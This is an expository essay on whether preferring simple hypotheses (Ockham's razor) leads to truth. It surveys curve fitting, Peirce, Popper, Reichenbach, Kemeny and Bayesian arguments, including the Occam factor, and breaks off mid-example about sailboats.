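# Simplicity as a method in science: does starting with simple hypotheses lead to the truth?

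## Why would preferring simple hypotheses help anyone find the truth?

Ockham's razor is the rule to prefer the simplest hypothesis compatible with the data. A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a question about the world, such as which law connects two quantities or how many causes an illness has. The rule is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century theologian and logician, but it was already common in the thirteenth century, when scholars drew it from Aristotle. The philosopher John Norton points out in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* that the famous wording about not multiplying entities beyond necessity appears nowhere in Ockham's writings. Scientists now also apply the rule to causes, independent principles and the adjustable constants in an equation. In practice, they often try the simple hypothesis first and complicate it only when observations rule it out.

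Most philosophers hold that simpler theories are better, other things being equal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. It is much less clear why they are better. In *Simplicity in scientific theories*, Elliott Sober (1998) finds their practical and aesthetic appeal obvious but is puzzled by how simplicity could be a guide to truth. The puzzle is hardest if the world is complicated, because someone who starts with simple hypotheses will then often start with a false one.

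### Many curves through the same points

Curve fitting is the standard illustration. Suppose an experimenter measures a quantity y at x = 1, 2 and 3 to learn how y depends on x. The instrument is imperfect, so each reading gives an interval (an error bar) that contains the true value. All three intervals run from 4.9 to 5.1, and the four curves below pass through all of them.

| Curve | y at x = 1, 2, 3 | y at x = 10 |
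|---|---|---|
| y = 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| y = 5 + 0.04(x − 2) | 4.96, 5, 5.04 | 5.32 |
| y = 5 + 0.05(x − 2)² | 5.05, 5, 5.05 | 8.2 |
| y = 5 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 5, 5, 5 | 509 |

The curve in the bottom row agrees exactly with the constant at every measured point but differs greatly from it at x = 10. Multiplying its product of brackets by any number keeps the agreement at 1, 2 and 3, and the right choice of number gives any value one likes at x = 10. The same problem arises however many points the experimenter measures, because a product with one bracket for each point is zero at all of them. Adding a multiple of that product to a curve that fits gives another curve that fits, so the data alone never single out one curve.

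All four curves are polynomials, sums of whole-number powers of x, each multiplied by a constant. The degree of a polynomial is the highest power in it, so a constant has degree 0, a tilted line 1 and a parabola 2. Scientists usually want to settle the form of a law before its exact numbers, so "hypothesis" here means a whole family of curves. The linear hypothesis, y = a + bx, is the claim that some values of a and b give the true law. Constants left open in this way are called free parameters. The constant hypothesis has one, the linear has two, and the quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², has three. To keep the families from overlapping, a law counts as linear only if b is not zero, and as quadratic only if c is not zero.

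Real measurements have random errors. In an example from *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober 2002), someone heats a sealed pot and plots the pressure inside against the temperature. Scientists will sometimes reject a bumpy curve that hits every point in favour of a smooth one that narrowly misses them. One reason is to avoid overfitting, which is adjusting a flexible model to accidental noise and so making it predict new data worse. Overfitting isn't a concern with hard-edged intervals. Every curve in the table fits, so any reason to prefer the constant must be something other than fit.

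### The strategy, stated exactly

A method is a rule that says which hypothesis to adopt, if any, after any possible body of data. An investigator following the method considered here adopts the simplest hypothesis compatible with the data, keeps it until the data rule it out, and only then moves to a more complex one. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly (2007) gives a slightly more permissive version, in which the investigator may also decline to answer, but may never adopt a hypothesis more complex than the data require or drop the simplest one while it is still the simplest.

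The method selects the constant hypothesis for the three readings. Now suppose a fourth measurement, at x = 10, puts y between 5.2 and 5.4. No constant lies both in that interval and in the earlier ones, so the constant hypothesis is false. The line in the table still fits, and so does a cubic, y = 5 + 0.0006(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives about 5.30 at x = 10. The method then selects the linear hypothesis until a further reading rules out every straight line.

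This method will reach the truth if the true law is a polynomial of some finite degree and the experimenter can keep measuring at new points with ever narrower intervals. Suppose the true law is cubic. Four points completely determine a polynomial of degree three or less, so once the intervals around four values are narrow enough, no constant, line or parabola fits them all. The cubic hypothesis never fails, because it is true. The method therefore arrives at "cubic" after at most three moves upward and stays there. Settling on the true answer at some point and keeping it is called convergence. An experimenter can converge without knowing it because, as Kelly describes, finitely many open intervals always leave a little room to bend the curve, so a term of higher degree may be present but too small to see.

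### Because the world is simple, or for some other reason

People who follow this strategy defend it in quite different ways, and the defences are easy to run together.

The oldest defence of preferring simple hypotheses is the ontological claim that the world is simple. In *Parsimony*, Sober finds this defence in the founders of modern science. Copernicus wrote that nature often prefers to endow one cause with many effects. Newton's first rule of reasoning admits no more causes than suffice to explain the appearances, because nature does nothing in vain. Leibniz held that God had made the best of all possible worlds, the one simplest in hypotheses and richest in phenomena. Sober observes that each of them based a rule of method on a claim about the world, and based that claim on God. Newton made this connection himself in an unpublished manuscript, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive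 Science.

Einstein defended the preference for simplicity on secular grounds. He thought the experience of physics so far justified the belief that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists difficulties with this argument. The problems scientists have solved may be the ones that happened to have simple solutions, which would make them a poor sample of nature. And if every extrapolation from past to future already relies on a preference for simplicity, extrapolating from the past success of simple theories cannot justify that preference. Simple theories also have a mixed record. Early in the twentieth century, physicists thought matter consisted only of protons and electrons, but they later added neutrons, neutrinos and two further forces. The biologist Francis Crick called Occam's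 razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology.

In physics, too, a simpler hypothesis has turned out to be false. Until 1957 physicists generally assumed that the basic laws don't distinguish between left and right, so the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. This assumption, called the conservation of parity, is simpler than a law that has to specify handedness, but it is false for the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham's Razor, and Truth*, call the failure shocking and remark that simplicity had favoured parity so strongly that its refutation led to a Nobel Prize, which went to Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang. The episode counts against the belief that the simpler hypothesis is always true. It is much weaker evidence against the strategy of starting with simple hypotheses, since physicists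 who held to parity until the evidence excluded it, and then gave it up, were following that strategy.

A pragmatic defence of simple hypotheses is that they are easier to state, remember and calculate with, which requires no claim about nature. Norton's example is Edwin Hubble, who in 1929 proposed that distant galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. Hubble could have fitted a tenth-degree polynomial, but a straight line was far easier to handle. If the line was wrong, new data would also probably expose the error sooner, because a tenth-degree curve can bend to fit many more patterns of data. These advantages are real, but convenience by itself is not evidence that galaxies obey a linear law.

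The remaining defence is methodological and holds that preferring simple hypotheses serves inquiry whether or not the truth is simple. *Parsimony* presents this idea as the opposite of the theological one. On this view, the razor is part of what it means to be rational and applies "no matter what the world is like". Sober himself doubts that any defence is so independent of the facts. In *Let's razor Ockham's razor* he argues that simplicity can make a hypothesis more plausible only given assumptions about the subject, and that these assumptions differ from one science to another.

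One of his illustrations is Crick's argument that all present life descends from a single ancestor, because nearly all organisms share one genetic code. The argument depends on two biological facts. The code is arbitrary, in that many others would have worked equally well, and an organism that alters its code is likely to be harmed. Given those facts, a shared code is what one would expect from a single origin and would be very surprising after, say, 27 separate ones. Without them, the fact that one origin is fewer than 27 would be no evidence for a single ancestor.

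Sober's objection applies most strongly to the claim that one hypothesis is more plausible than another because it is simpler. A policy for conducting an inquiry over time might be defensible without that claim, just as it can make sense to search the nearest room first without thinking the keys are likelier to be there. Norton, who otherwise sides with Sober, accepts this much. He thinks it "still good advice to investigate the simplest hypothesis first" even if simpler hypotheses are no likelier to be true. But he considers the reasons for this advice pragmatic, and he views Kelly's mathematical work on the subject the same way. Kelly disagrees, arguing that a policy which brings people to true beliefs more directly has a connection with truth that mere convenience lacks. The disagreement matters because an investigator who accepts only Norton's reading learns what to test next but not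 what to believe in the meantime.

### The dilemma

Plato's *Meno* contains a puzzle about all inquiry. A person who already knows the answer has no need to look for it, and a person who does not know it would not recognise it when they found it. Kelly adapts the puzzle to Ockham's razor. If we already know that the truth is simple, we do not need the razor, since we are merely applying what we know. If we do not know that, it is unclear what entitles us to proceed as though the truth were simple.

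An earlier paper by Kelly (2005), *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, puts the second half of the dilemma more vividly. An instrument can indicate only what it is sensitive to, so a thermometer stuck at one reading carries no information about the temperature. After the first three measurements, the razor yields "constant" whether the true law is constant or the gently tilted line, so its answer at that stage cannot indicate which law is true. The comparison is a little unfair to the razor as a whole, which does respond to data; its answer changed from "constant" after the fourth reading. But the comparison does apply to the part that needs defending, the choice among hypotheses that the data have not yet separated.

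One could justify preferring simple hypotheses by supposing that a benevolent Creator with a taste for elegance made the world. Simple hypotheses would then be more likely to be true, even on questions nobody has yet asked. This argument is valid, but its premise is far more doubtful than the modest scientific conclusions it is meant to support. Theologians also disagree about whether a good God would create a simple world. Ockham thought that God does many things by more means than necessary, because he so wills.

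The modern replacement is evolution. Perhaps natural selection shaped humans to find simple the hypotheses that tend to be true. This has some appeal for tracking animals or judging distances. Kelly replies that selection acted on our ancestors through the problems they faced, and it is hard to see how that could have tuned anyone's judgment about questions never encountered before, such as the symmetries of subatomic forces. It would be circular to argue that a sense of simplicity that works on familiar questions probably works on unfamiliar ones too, because that inference extends a pattern beyond the known cases in the simplest available way and so relies on the preference it is meant to justify.

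Another response appeals to the merits of simple theories, which unify scattered facts, explain more with less and, as Karl Popper stressed, are easier to test. But if the truth is complex, it lacks these merits, and inferring that it is simple because a simple truth would be more satisfying is, in Kelly's phrase, wishful thinking. Some philosophers answer that explanation is a goal of science in its own right, alongside truth. If they are right, that is a reason to want simple theories, but it doesn't make those theories more likely to be true. Assigning simple hypotheses a higher prior probability, meaning their probability before the data are considered, doesn't help either, because the dispute is about whether that bias is justified.

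These replies all try to show that the simple answer is probably right, or at least to give a reason for treating it so. A methodological justification need only show that the method does well as the inquiry goes on. Convergence to the truth seems the natural standard, and the razor meets it in the polynomial example, but so do many other methods. An investigator could announce that the law has degree seven, repeat this through the first thousand measurements whatever they show, and follow the razor from then on. This investigator would also converge to the truth in every case in which the razor does. As the philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1967, requiring eventual success does not constrain what anyone believes in the short run. A preference for simplicity does not help us find the truth merely because it does not prevent us from getting there. Kelly compares that reasoning to saying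 that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it. Any methodological justification for the razor must show that it does better on the way to the truth than insisting on degree seven.

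## What did early defenders of trying simple hypotheses first claim?

The first philosophers to defend Ockham's razor as a policy for inquiry, rather than a belief about nature, set themselves a lower standard. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of hypothesis as a question of economy.

### Saving time and labour

In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, written in 1901, Peirce observes that disproving a single hypothesis often takes the whole working lives of several able people, while physics sometimes has infinitely many candidates. He adds that the consequences of simple hypotheses are the easiest to work out and compare with observation, so investigators can get rid of a wrong one "at less expense than any others". He concludes that they should examine simple hypotheses first.

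This argument is about which hypotheses to test first. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce imagines one hypothesis that takes two or three days to test and another that takes a month. He thinks the quicker one should be tested first, even if it seems much less likely to be true.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose hypothesis A takes 3 days to test and B takes 30, at most one of them is true, and the investigator stops on finding a true one. Let A have probability p and B probability q. Starting with A takes 3 days, plus another 30 if A fails, for an average of 33 − 30p days. Starting with B takes an average of 33 − 3q days. Starting with A is therefore faster on average whenever p is more than a tenth of q. If A has a 6% chance of being true and B a 50% chance, the averages are 31.2 and 31.5 days, so the investigator should test A first even though it has a 94% chance of being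 false.

Peirce's economic argument therefore gives no reason to believe the hypothesis we test first. He knew this. He called proposing a hypothesis "abduction", and in *On the Justification of Abduction* he holds that it "only concludes interrogatively". All hypotheses that explain the facts are logically admissible, and choosing among them is an economic matter. He wanted investigators to be enthusiastic about the hypothesis they were testing, since a mere sceptic would not do the experiment justice, but uncommitted enough to risk having it refuted the next morning.

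Peirce thought a simple hypothesis could be useful even when it failed. Someone who suspects that y = a + bx² might do better to try y = cx first, because the gaps between that line and the data are easier to interpret. Peirce tried something similar with the chemical elements, supposing very roughly that atomic weights rise by 2.5 units at each step from potassium, at 39. The lighter elements mostly came within one unit of the rule, but tellurium was six units too heavy. He took such misfits as a hint that undiscovered heavier elements were contaminating the samples. He didn't put much weight on this explanation, and it was wrong about tellurium, which does weigh about what chemists had measured.

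Peirce also had an argument about truth. He believed that humans have an instinct for guessing right about mechanics and about how people and some animals think. In those subjects, he held, the hypothesis that seems simplest to the human mind deserves the first trial "with great confidence". For other subjects, he says only that perhaps we can do no better than follow the same rule. His argument is a claim about how well our minds fit the world, and it faces the same difficulty as the appeal to evolution.

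Peirce's economic argument is sounder, but it supports starting with the hypotheses that take the least time and money to test, which aren't always the simplest. The hypothesis that protons last for ever is about as simple as a hypothesis gets, yet to test it physicists have had to monitor huge underground tanks of water for decades.

### Fewer observations to refute

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, made refutation the centre of scientific method because a single conflicting observation can refute a universal law, while no number of observations can prove one. Popper (1962) says scientists should propose theories boldly, try hard to show that they are wrong, and accept the survivors tentatively. He linked this method to the razor by claiming, in a 1934 book, that simpler theories are easier to falsify. In his later *Conjectures and Refutations*, he therefore recommends always trying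 the simplest theories first because they offer "the best chance to submit them to severe tests".

He measured ease of falsification by counting. Suppose that astronomers can plot the positions of a planet exactly. Some straight line passes through any two points, so two points can never refute the hypothesis that the path is straight, but a third can. A circle has three free constants, two for the position of its centre and one for its radius. Three points that don't lie on a line always fix a circle, and a fourth can then miss it. The general conic (the family that contains ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) has the equation

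Ax² + Bxy + Cy² + Dx + Ey + F = 0.

The general equation of a conic has six constants, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves the curve unchanged, so only five are free. Any five points lie on some conic, so it takes a sixth to refute the hypothesis that the curve is a conic.

| Shape of the path | Free constants | Fewest points that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 |
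| Circle | 3 | 4 |
| Parabola, at any tilt | 4 | 5 |
| General conic | 5 | 6 |

Statistical learning theory later made a related quantity, the VC dimension, central to its own account of what a set of hypotheses can fit.

Popper's historical example is Johannes Kepler, who began with the hypothesis that Mars moves in a circle and ended with an ellipse. Popper thought Kepler succeeded partly because he started with the circle. The observations clearly contradicted it, and Popper counted this refutation as Kepler's first real success. A hypothesis that was harder to test, he thought, might have left Kepler with no result at all.

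None of this makes the simple hypothesis more likely to be true, and Popper held that it is less likely. A circle is an ellipse with equal axes, so the claim that an orbit is a circle cannot be more probable than the claim that it is an ellipse of some kind. Popper welcomed this because he wanted theories that rule out a great deal and so run a high risk of being wrong.

However, equating simplicity with falsifiability has an awkward result. If we add the claim that all swans are white to Newton's law of gravitation, everything that would refute Newton's law would also refute the combination, and so would a black swan. The combined theory is easier to falsify, so on Popper's account it should be simpler, and scientists should try it before Newton's law on its own. Popper later restricted the comparison to theories that address at least some of the same problems. But both theories here address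 the motion of the planets, so the restriction does not obviously help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle that handles the case better, which is that scientists should drop any part of a theory that doesn't help explain the data, since the data give that part no support. This seems right, but it is a point about evidence and doesn't depend on how easily anyone could refute the extra claim.

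The problem also arises when both hypotheses concern the same subject. The curve y = 5 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) has no free constants, so one reading can refute it. The hypothesis that y is constant, with its value left open, takes two readings to refute. If we judge simplicity only by the number of readings needed, the cubic is simpler than the constant hypothesis. Popper tried to deal with such cases by separating restrictions on a curve's form from restrictions that only fix its position, but he conceded that the line between them is hard to draw.

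Even without these difficulties, Popper's argument is only about what to test next. He thought that scientists may reasonably rely on a theory that survives its tests, but that they have "never inferred" it from the evidence. In *A Critique of Popper’s Views on Scientific Method*, Maxwell (1972) considers it a serious failing that Popper gave no reason to think his rules of method offer a better hope of achieving the aims of science than other rules. In curve fitting, for example, there are infinitely many false curves, so an investigator could keep refuting them as quickly as possible and never reach the true one.

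### Success, if success is possible

Unlike Popper, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach looked for a guarantee. He was responding to the problem of induction, which David Hume had raised in the eighteenth century. Hume's problem is that any argument that the future will resemble the past seems to assume that it will. Reichenbach replied in the 1930s that Hume had asked for too much. A surgeon who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient still has enough reason to operate if she knows that nothing else can. Likewise, Reichenbach thought, we can justify induction by proving that it will succeed if any method can, even if we can't prove that it will succeed.

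Peirce had made a similar claim. *Maximum Fidelity* (Kinkhabwala, 2018), a paper on statistical inference, quotes a passage in which he justifies induction on the ground that continuing with the same method must correct its errors. He adds that induction lends "no definite probability to its conclusion".

Reichenbach made the idea precise for frequencies. Suppose that m of the first n tosses of a coin land heads. The observed frequency, m/n, has the limit p if, for every margin however small, m/n eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. Reichenbach's rule of induction, which others call the straight rule, is to estimate the limit by the frequency observed so far. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the estimate is 0.6.

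1. To predict anything, we need to find the limits of frequencies.
2. We do not know whether the frequency in question has a limit.
3. If it has one, the straight rule's estimates will eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there. This follows from the definition of a limit.
4. If it has none, no method can find it.

Using the rule can therefore succeed, and it gives up nothing that another method could have achieved. Reichenbach compared this to fishing in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody knows whether there are fish there, but someone who wants to catch some should still cast the net.

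Reichenbach extended this argument to simplicity, after separating two meanings of the word. Descriptive simplicity concerns different ways of stating the same facts. Metres are simpler to calculate with than yards and inches, but every length in one system has an equivalent in the other, so choosing between them is only a matter of convenience. Inductive simplicity concerns hypotheses that agree on the observations so far but disagree about later ones. A smooth curve and a wildly oscillating one through the same points express different laws, and a scientist who prefers the smooth curve is betting that later observations will fit it. Reichenbach insisted that this preference needs a justification other than convenience.

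To supply one, he began by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. If the true law is a continuous curve, the chain of lines will get as close to it as anyone likes as the experimenter adds accurate readings between the old ones. Physicists also expect rates of change, such as velocity and acceleration, to vary continuously. The slope of a chain of straight lines jumps at each corner, so they draw a smooth curve instead.

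This argument works only between the observed points. Reichenbach accepted that a set of observations does not justify extending a curve far beyond them, and he advised a physicist with nothing else to go on to admit ignorance. His argument therefore leaves out much of what makes the choice of curve important. The constant and the cubic that agree at x = 1, 2 and 3 are never more than 0.4 apart between those points, but the argument does not favour either of them at x = 10, where they are far apart.

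Salmon's objection about the short run applies here too. He had studied under Reichenbach and defended Reichenbach's approach for years, but he recognised that infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee as the straight rule. One such rule adds 30/n to the observed frequency of heads after n tosses, capping the estimate at 1. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it estimates 0.9, while the straight rule estimates 0.6. After 10,000 tosses, the two estimates differ by at most 0.003, and the difference approaches zero as the tosses continue, so if the straight rule converges to the limit, this rule does too. For any number between 0 and 1, some convergent rule gives that number as the current estimate.

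Reichenbach had noticed these rules. He replied that adding no correction carries the smallest risk, since an arbitrary correction may slow convergence. But a correction may also speed convergence up. If the true limit is 0.9, the corrected estimate after 100 tosses is exactly right and the straight rule's estimate is badly wrong. Preferring the straight rule because large corrections are unlikely to help would assume something about coins, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

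In *On vindicating induction*, Salmon tried to eliminate the rivals with two further conditions. First, the estimates must obey the arithmetic of frequencies. The rule that adds 30/n breaks this condition, because it gives 0.9 for heads and 0.7 for tails, which add up to more than 1. Second, the estimate must not depend on the language used to describe the evidence. Suppose a rule estimates the frequency of red balls in an urn by adding 1 to the number of reds drawn and dividing by the number of draws plus the number of colour categories. After 6 reds in 10 draws, it gives 7/12 if the categories are red and not red, but 7/13 if they are red, blue and green.

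The straight rule passes both tests only if Salmon also restricts the words that may describe the evidence. Otherwise it runs into a puzzle devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a stone "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the straight rule predicts that practically all emeralds are green and that practically all are grue. But an emerald left unexamined cannot be both. Salmon had to exclude words like "grue", and it is hard to give a reason for this that does not look like a preference for simplicity. Decades later, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon (1991) still thought the problem profoundly important but acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

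### Working down a list

In 1953 the mathematician John Kemeny proved that a method that always selects the simplest hypothesis compatible with the data will converge to the truth, provided that the truth is somewhere on the list of hypotheses ordered by simplicity.

1. Arrange the hypotheses in a list, simplest first, so that each has only finitely many ahead of it.
2. Suppose the true hypothesis is in place k. Then there are k − 1 hypotheses ahead of it, all of them false.
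3. Suppose also that the data will eventually refute each of those. Because there are finitely many, there comes a time when the data have refuted them all.
4. The data never refute the true hypothesis.
5. From that time on, the true hypothesis is the first one on the list that the data allow, so the method selects it and keeps it.

The first step depends on only finitely many false hypotheses coming before the truth. If there were infinitely many, the data might eventually refute each one without ever having refuted them all. For example, if each hypothesis is a single polynomial with whole-number coefficients, listing them by degree alone would fail, because infinitely many constants would come before the first sloping line. Listing them by the sum of the degree and the absolute values of the coefficients works, because only finitely many polynomials share any one total.

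The argument answers the worry that we might go on refuting false curves forever, because the method eventually reaches the true one, however complex it is. But the proof uses simplicity only to order the hypotheses, and other orders work just as well. If we reverse the first million entries in the list of individual polynomials, each polynomial still has only finitely many ahead of it. Any two different polynomials agree at only finitely many values of x, so accurate enough readings at new points will refute any false ones ahead of the true one. The method still converges, although it now starts with the most complicated law in the first million.

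When the hypotheses are families of curves, such as "linear" and "quadratic", the order in which they are tried can matter. Suppose an investigator tries "quadratic" before "linear" and the true law is a straight line. The data can never rule out a slight bend, so they never refute "quadratic", and the investigator never moves on to "linear". The third step fails here. Trying the families in order of degree, lowest first, avoids this problem, as it did when the true law was cubic.

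This gives the razor an advantage only over rivals who wait for a refutation before changing hypotheses. An investigator who insists on degree seven for just the first thousand readings also avoids getting stuck on a hypothesis that is too complex. But if the law is a straight line, this investigator has to abandon "degree seven" even though no reading has refuted it.

Formal learning theory built on Reichenbach's idea of judging a method by where it ends up. Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, describes the field as a fusion of Reichenbach's standards of success with logic and the theory of computation. But too many methods meet those standards, so a defender of Ockham's razor still had to find something that sets it apart from other methods that converge. Kelly later looked for it in the drawbacks a method has before it converges, including how often it makes an investigator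 take back an answer.

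## Can probability theory supply the link without assuming a simple world?

Even if a method is guaranteed to succeed eventually, we still need to know how confident to be in a hypothesis today. Bayesians work this out by giving each hypothesis a prior probability and revising it as data arrive. If this procedure raised the probability of simple hypotheses without favouring them at the start, it would link simplicity to truth whether or not the world is simple.

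### A head start for simple laws

In 1921 the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed the simplicity postulate. Jeffreys later worded it as "the simpler laws have the greater prior probabilities" (quoted in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, 2019).

Their work addressed the difficulty of becoming confident in a general law. Suppose there are a million ravens, and someone who knows nothing about their colour considers every number of black ones, from none to a million, equally probable. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, this person should be 99.9% sure that the next will be black. But the probability that all million are black is only 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes spreading probability evenly in this way as denying, without evidence, that a general law is ever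 true.

The remedy is to give the law its own share of the prior probability. If "all ravens are black" starts at 10% and the other possibilities divide the remaining 90% evenly, the same 1,000 ravens raise the law's probability to about 99%. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) credit Wrinch and Jeffreys with this idea in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*.

So far this gives no reason to assign simple laws higher probabilities than complex ones. Jeffreys argued that the possible laws must form a list, and infinitely many probabilities can add up to 1 only if they eventually shrink, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. He had them shrink as the laws became more complex. Part of this follows from arithmetic. At most ten rival laws can each have a probability of 10% or more, so if there are finitely many laws at each level of complexity, the very complex ones must be improbable.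 But the arithmetic doesn't determine the order of the early entries. Someone could give the highest probability to the millionth law, just as Kemeny's proof of convergence still works with the first million entries reversed.

According to MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys*, Jeffreys also took it as a basic postulate that people can learn from experience, and he thought the simplicity postulate followed from this. However, learning that a law is true only requires giving it some probability above zero at the start, whether the law is simple or complex.

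The order is therefore a judgment about which laws nature is more likely to follow, and Jeffreys used it that way. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. One suggested explanation was that gravity weakens with a power of distance very slightly greater than 2. Jeffreys thought such an awkward number so improbable in advance that one could reject the suggestion immediately, even without its conflict with the Moon's motion. The suggestion was wrong, and general relativity later explained the orbit. But anyone who rejects it before looking at the evidence is relying on a belief about gravity.

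The postulate is weaker than Newton's claim that nature does nothing in vain, because it allows for complex laws. But it is still an ontological assumption, or very close to one, since it amounts to a bet that the truth is near the simple end of the list. *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity* (2008) calls it an "unproved faith in simplicity". In one of the paper's examples, most people who see the numbers from 1 to 10 expect 11 next, but the numbers divisible by the sum of their own digits also begin with 1 to 10 and continue with 12.

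### Starting from equal odds

A better Bayesian argument gives the simple and the complex hypothesis the same prior probability. It uses Bayes's theorem, which for two hypotheses A and B takes the form

P(A given data) / P(B given data) = [P(data given A) / P(data given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data given that hypothesis. If two hypotheses have equal priors, the one with the higher likelihood is more probable given the data. A flexible hypothesis is compatible with many outcomes, but it cannot make them all very probable because their probabilities must add up to 1. A simple hypothesis that concentrates its probability on a few outcomes gains support when one of them occurs.

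Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times. The simple hypothesis, "fair", is that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5. The flexible hypothesis, "biased", is that the chance is some other number between 0 and 1, with intervals of equal width equally probable.

If the coin is fair, all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of heads and tails are equally probable. About 6.14 × 10²⁸ of them contain exactly 55 heads, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰, so the probability of 55 heads is about 0.0485.

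If the coin is biased, every number of heads from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101 or about 0.0099. We can model the chance of heads as a random number between 0 and 1, and the tosses as 100 more random numbers, each counting as heads if it is below the first. The number of heads then depends only on where the first number ranks among all 101, and every rank is equally probable.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if biased | What the data favour |
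|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | fair, 8.0 to 1 |
| 55 | 0.0485 | 0.0099 | fair, 4.9 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | fair, 1.1 to 1 |
| 65 | 0.00086 | 0.0099 | biased, 11 to 1 |

With equal priors, 55 heads raise the probability that the coin is fair from 50% to 83%, and 65 heads lower it to 8%.

In 100 tosses, 55 heads favor the simple hypothesis that the coin is fair. A coin with a 0.55 chance of heads makes that result 1.65 times as probable as a fair coin does. But the hypothesis that the coin is biased also covers chances such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make 55 heads practically impossible. Averaged over the whole range, the probability of 55 heads is about one-eighth of what the best value gives. At 60 heads, the best value fits 7.5 times as well as 0.5, which nearly makes up for this reduction. At 65, it fits almost 100 times as well, so the result favors bias.

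Statisticians call this penalty the Occam factor. *It's all in your head* (2026) contrasts it with the approach of Wrinch and Jeffreys, who deliberately built a preference for simplicity into their priors. The Occam factor arises automatically from averaging over an unknown constant instead of choosing its best value.

### Kelly's charge of circularity

Kelly considers this argument circular as well. A hypothesis with a free parameter spreads its prior probability over the parameter's possible values. In the coin example, the single value 0.5 starts with a probability of 1/2, while all the values between 0.545 and 0.555 together start with 1/200. On Kelly's view, the calculation merely passes this initial bias toward the simple hypothesis through Bayes's theorem. The same complaint applies to the Bayesian information criterion, a common shortcut for such calculations with large samples.

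The preference for the fair coin depends on the extra prior weight given to 0.5. If the investigator instead spreads the prior evenly over every chance of heads, then after the same 55 heads, a very narrow range around 0.55 is 1.65 times as probable as an equally narrow range around 0.5.

Bayesians can correctly reply that the investigator asked whether the coin is fair, and that giving each answer a probability of 1/2 is even-handed about that question. An investigator can also try to be even-handed about the possible values of the coin's probability of heads, but no prior does both. Kelly objects to treating the first kind of even-handedness as if it involved no preference among the ways the world might be.

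A better reply is that spreading the prior evenly isn't neutral either. It gives "exactly 0.5" a probability of zero, and Bayes's theorem can never raise a probability of zero. The investigator would have rejected the fair coin before the first toss, much as the even spread over ravens practically excluded the general law. This answers anyone who thinks an even spread avoids assumptions, but it only supports giving some exact hypotheses their own share of the prior, and those hypotheses need not be simple. An investigator who gave half the prior to a chance of exactly 0.55, and spread the rest evenly, would find that 55 heads favoured that value by about 8 to 1.

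Most people would choose 0.5 because they know that a coin's two sides are nearly alike. So Bayesians can also reply that the extra weight often comes from knowledge of the subject. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an example in 1932, which Etz and Wagenmakers reconstruct. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random have an 11/12 probability of lying on different pairs. The traits of genes on different pairs appear in new combinations in half the offspring on average, while for genes on the same pair the rate is somewhere between zero and a half.

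Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations. This proportion, 40%, is well short of half, and it lowers the probability that the genes lie on different chromosome pairs from 92% to about 3%. The large prior on a proportion of exactly one half comes from counting chromosomes, so it is hard to object to. But it depends on how many chromosomes primulas have and would not support a general preference for simple hypotheses.

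Some Bayesians stress that the Occam factor penalises vague predictions however the investigator divides the prior between the two hypotheses. They are right, but a complex hypothesis need not be vague. Suppose "biased" meant only that the chance of heads lies between 0.5 and 0.6, with the prior spread evenly over that range. It would still have a free parameter that "fair" lacks, yet 55 heads would now favour it by about 1.4 to 1. The size of the penalty, and sometimes which hypothesis the data favour, depends on how the investigator spreads the prior within the flexible hypothesis.

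Finally, a Bayesian can accept Kelly's charge. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes an "establishment view" on which priors express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and probability theory only makes a person's beliefs consistent with one another. Someone who holds this view can still prefer simple hypotheses, but has given up on deriving that preference from probability theory.

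### When likelihoods alone favour the simpler hypothesis

In *The probabilistic turn*, Sober (2015) points out that Bayesians can explain the value of simplicity only if the simpler hypothesis has a higher prior or a higher likelihood. He thinks likelihoods can sometimes provide the explanation, and gives an example about sailboats.

Susan sees a red boat on a lake on Monday and a red boat on Tuesday. Before she looks each day, the boat she will see has a 0.2 chance of being green, 0.3 of being red and 0.5 of being blue. If she saw the same boat twice, and boats keep their colour, the probability of red on both days is 0.3. If she saw two boats with independent colours, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The sightings therefore favour one boat over two by about 3.3 to 1. Two green sightings would favour one boat by 5 to 1, and two blue sightings by only 2 to 1, because two different boats are more likely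 to match in a common colour.

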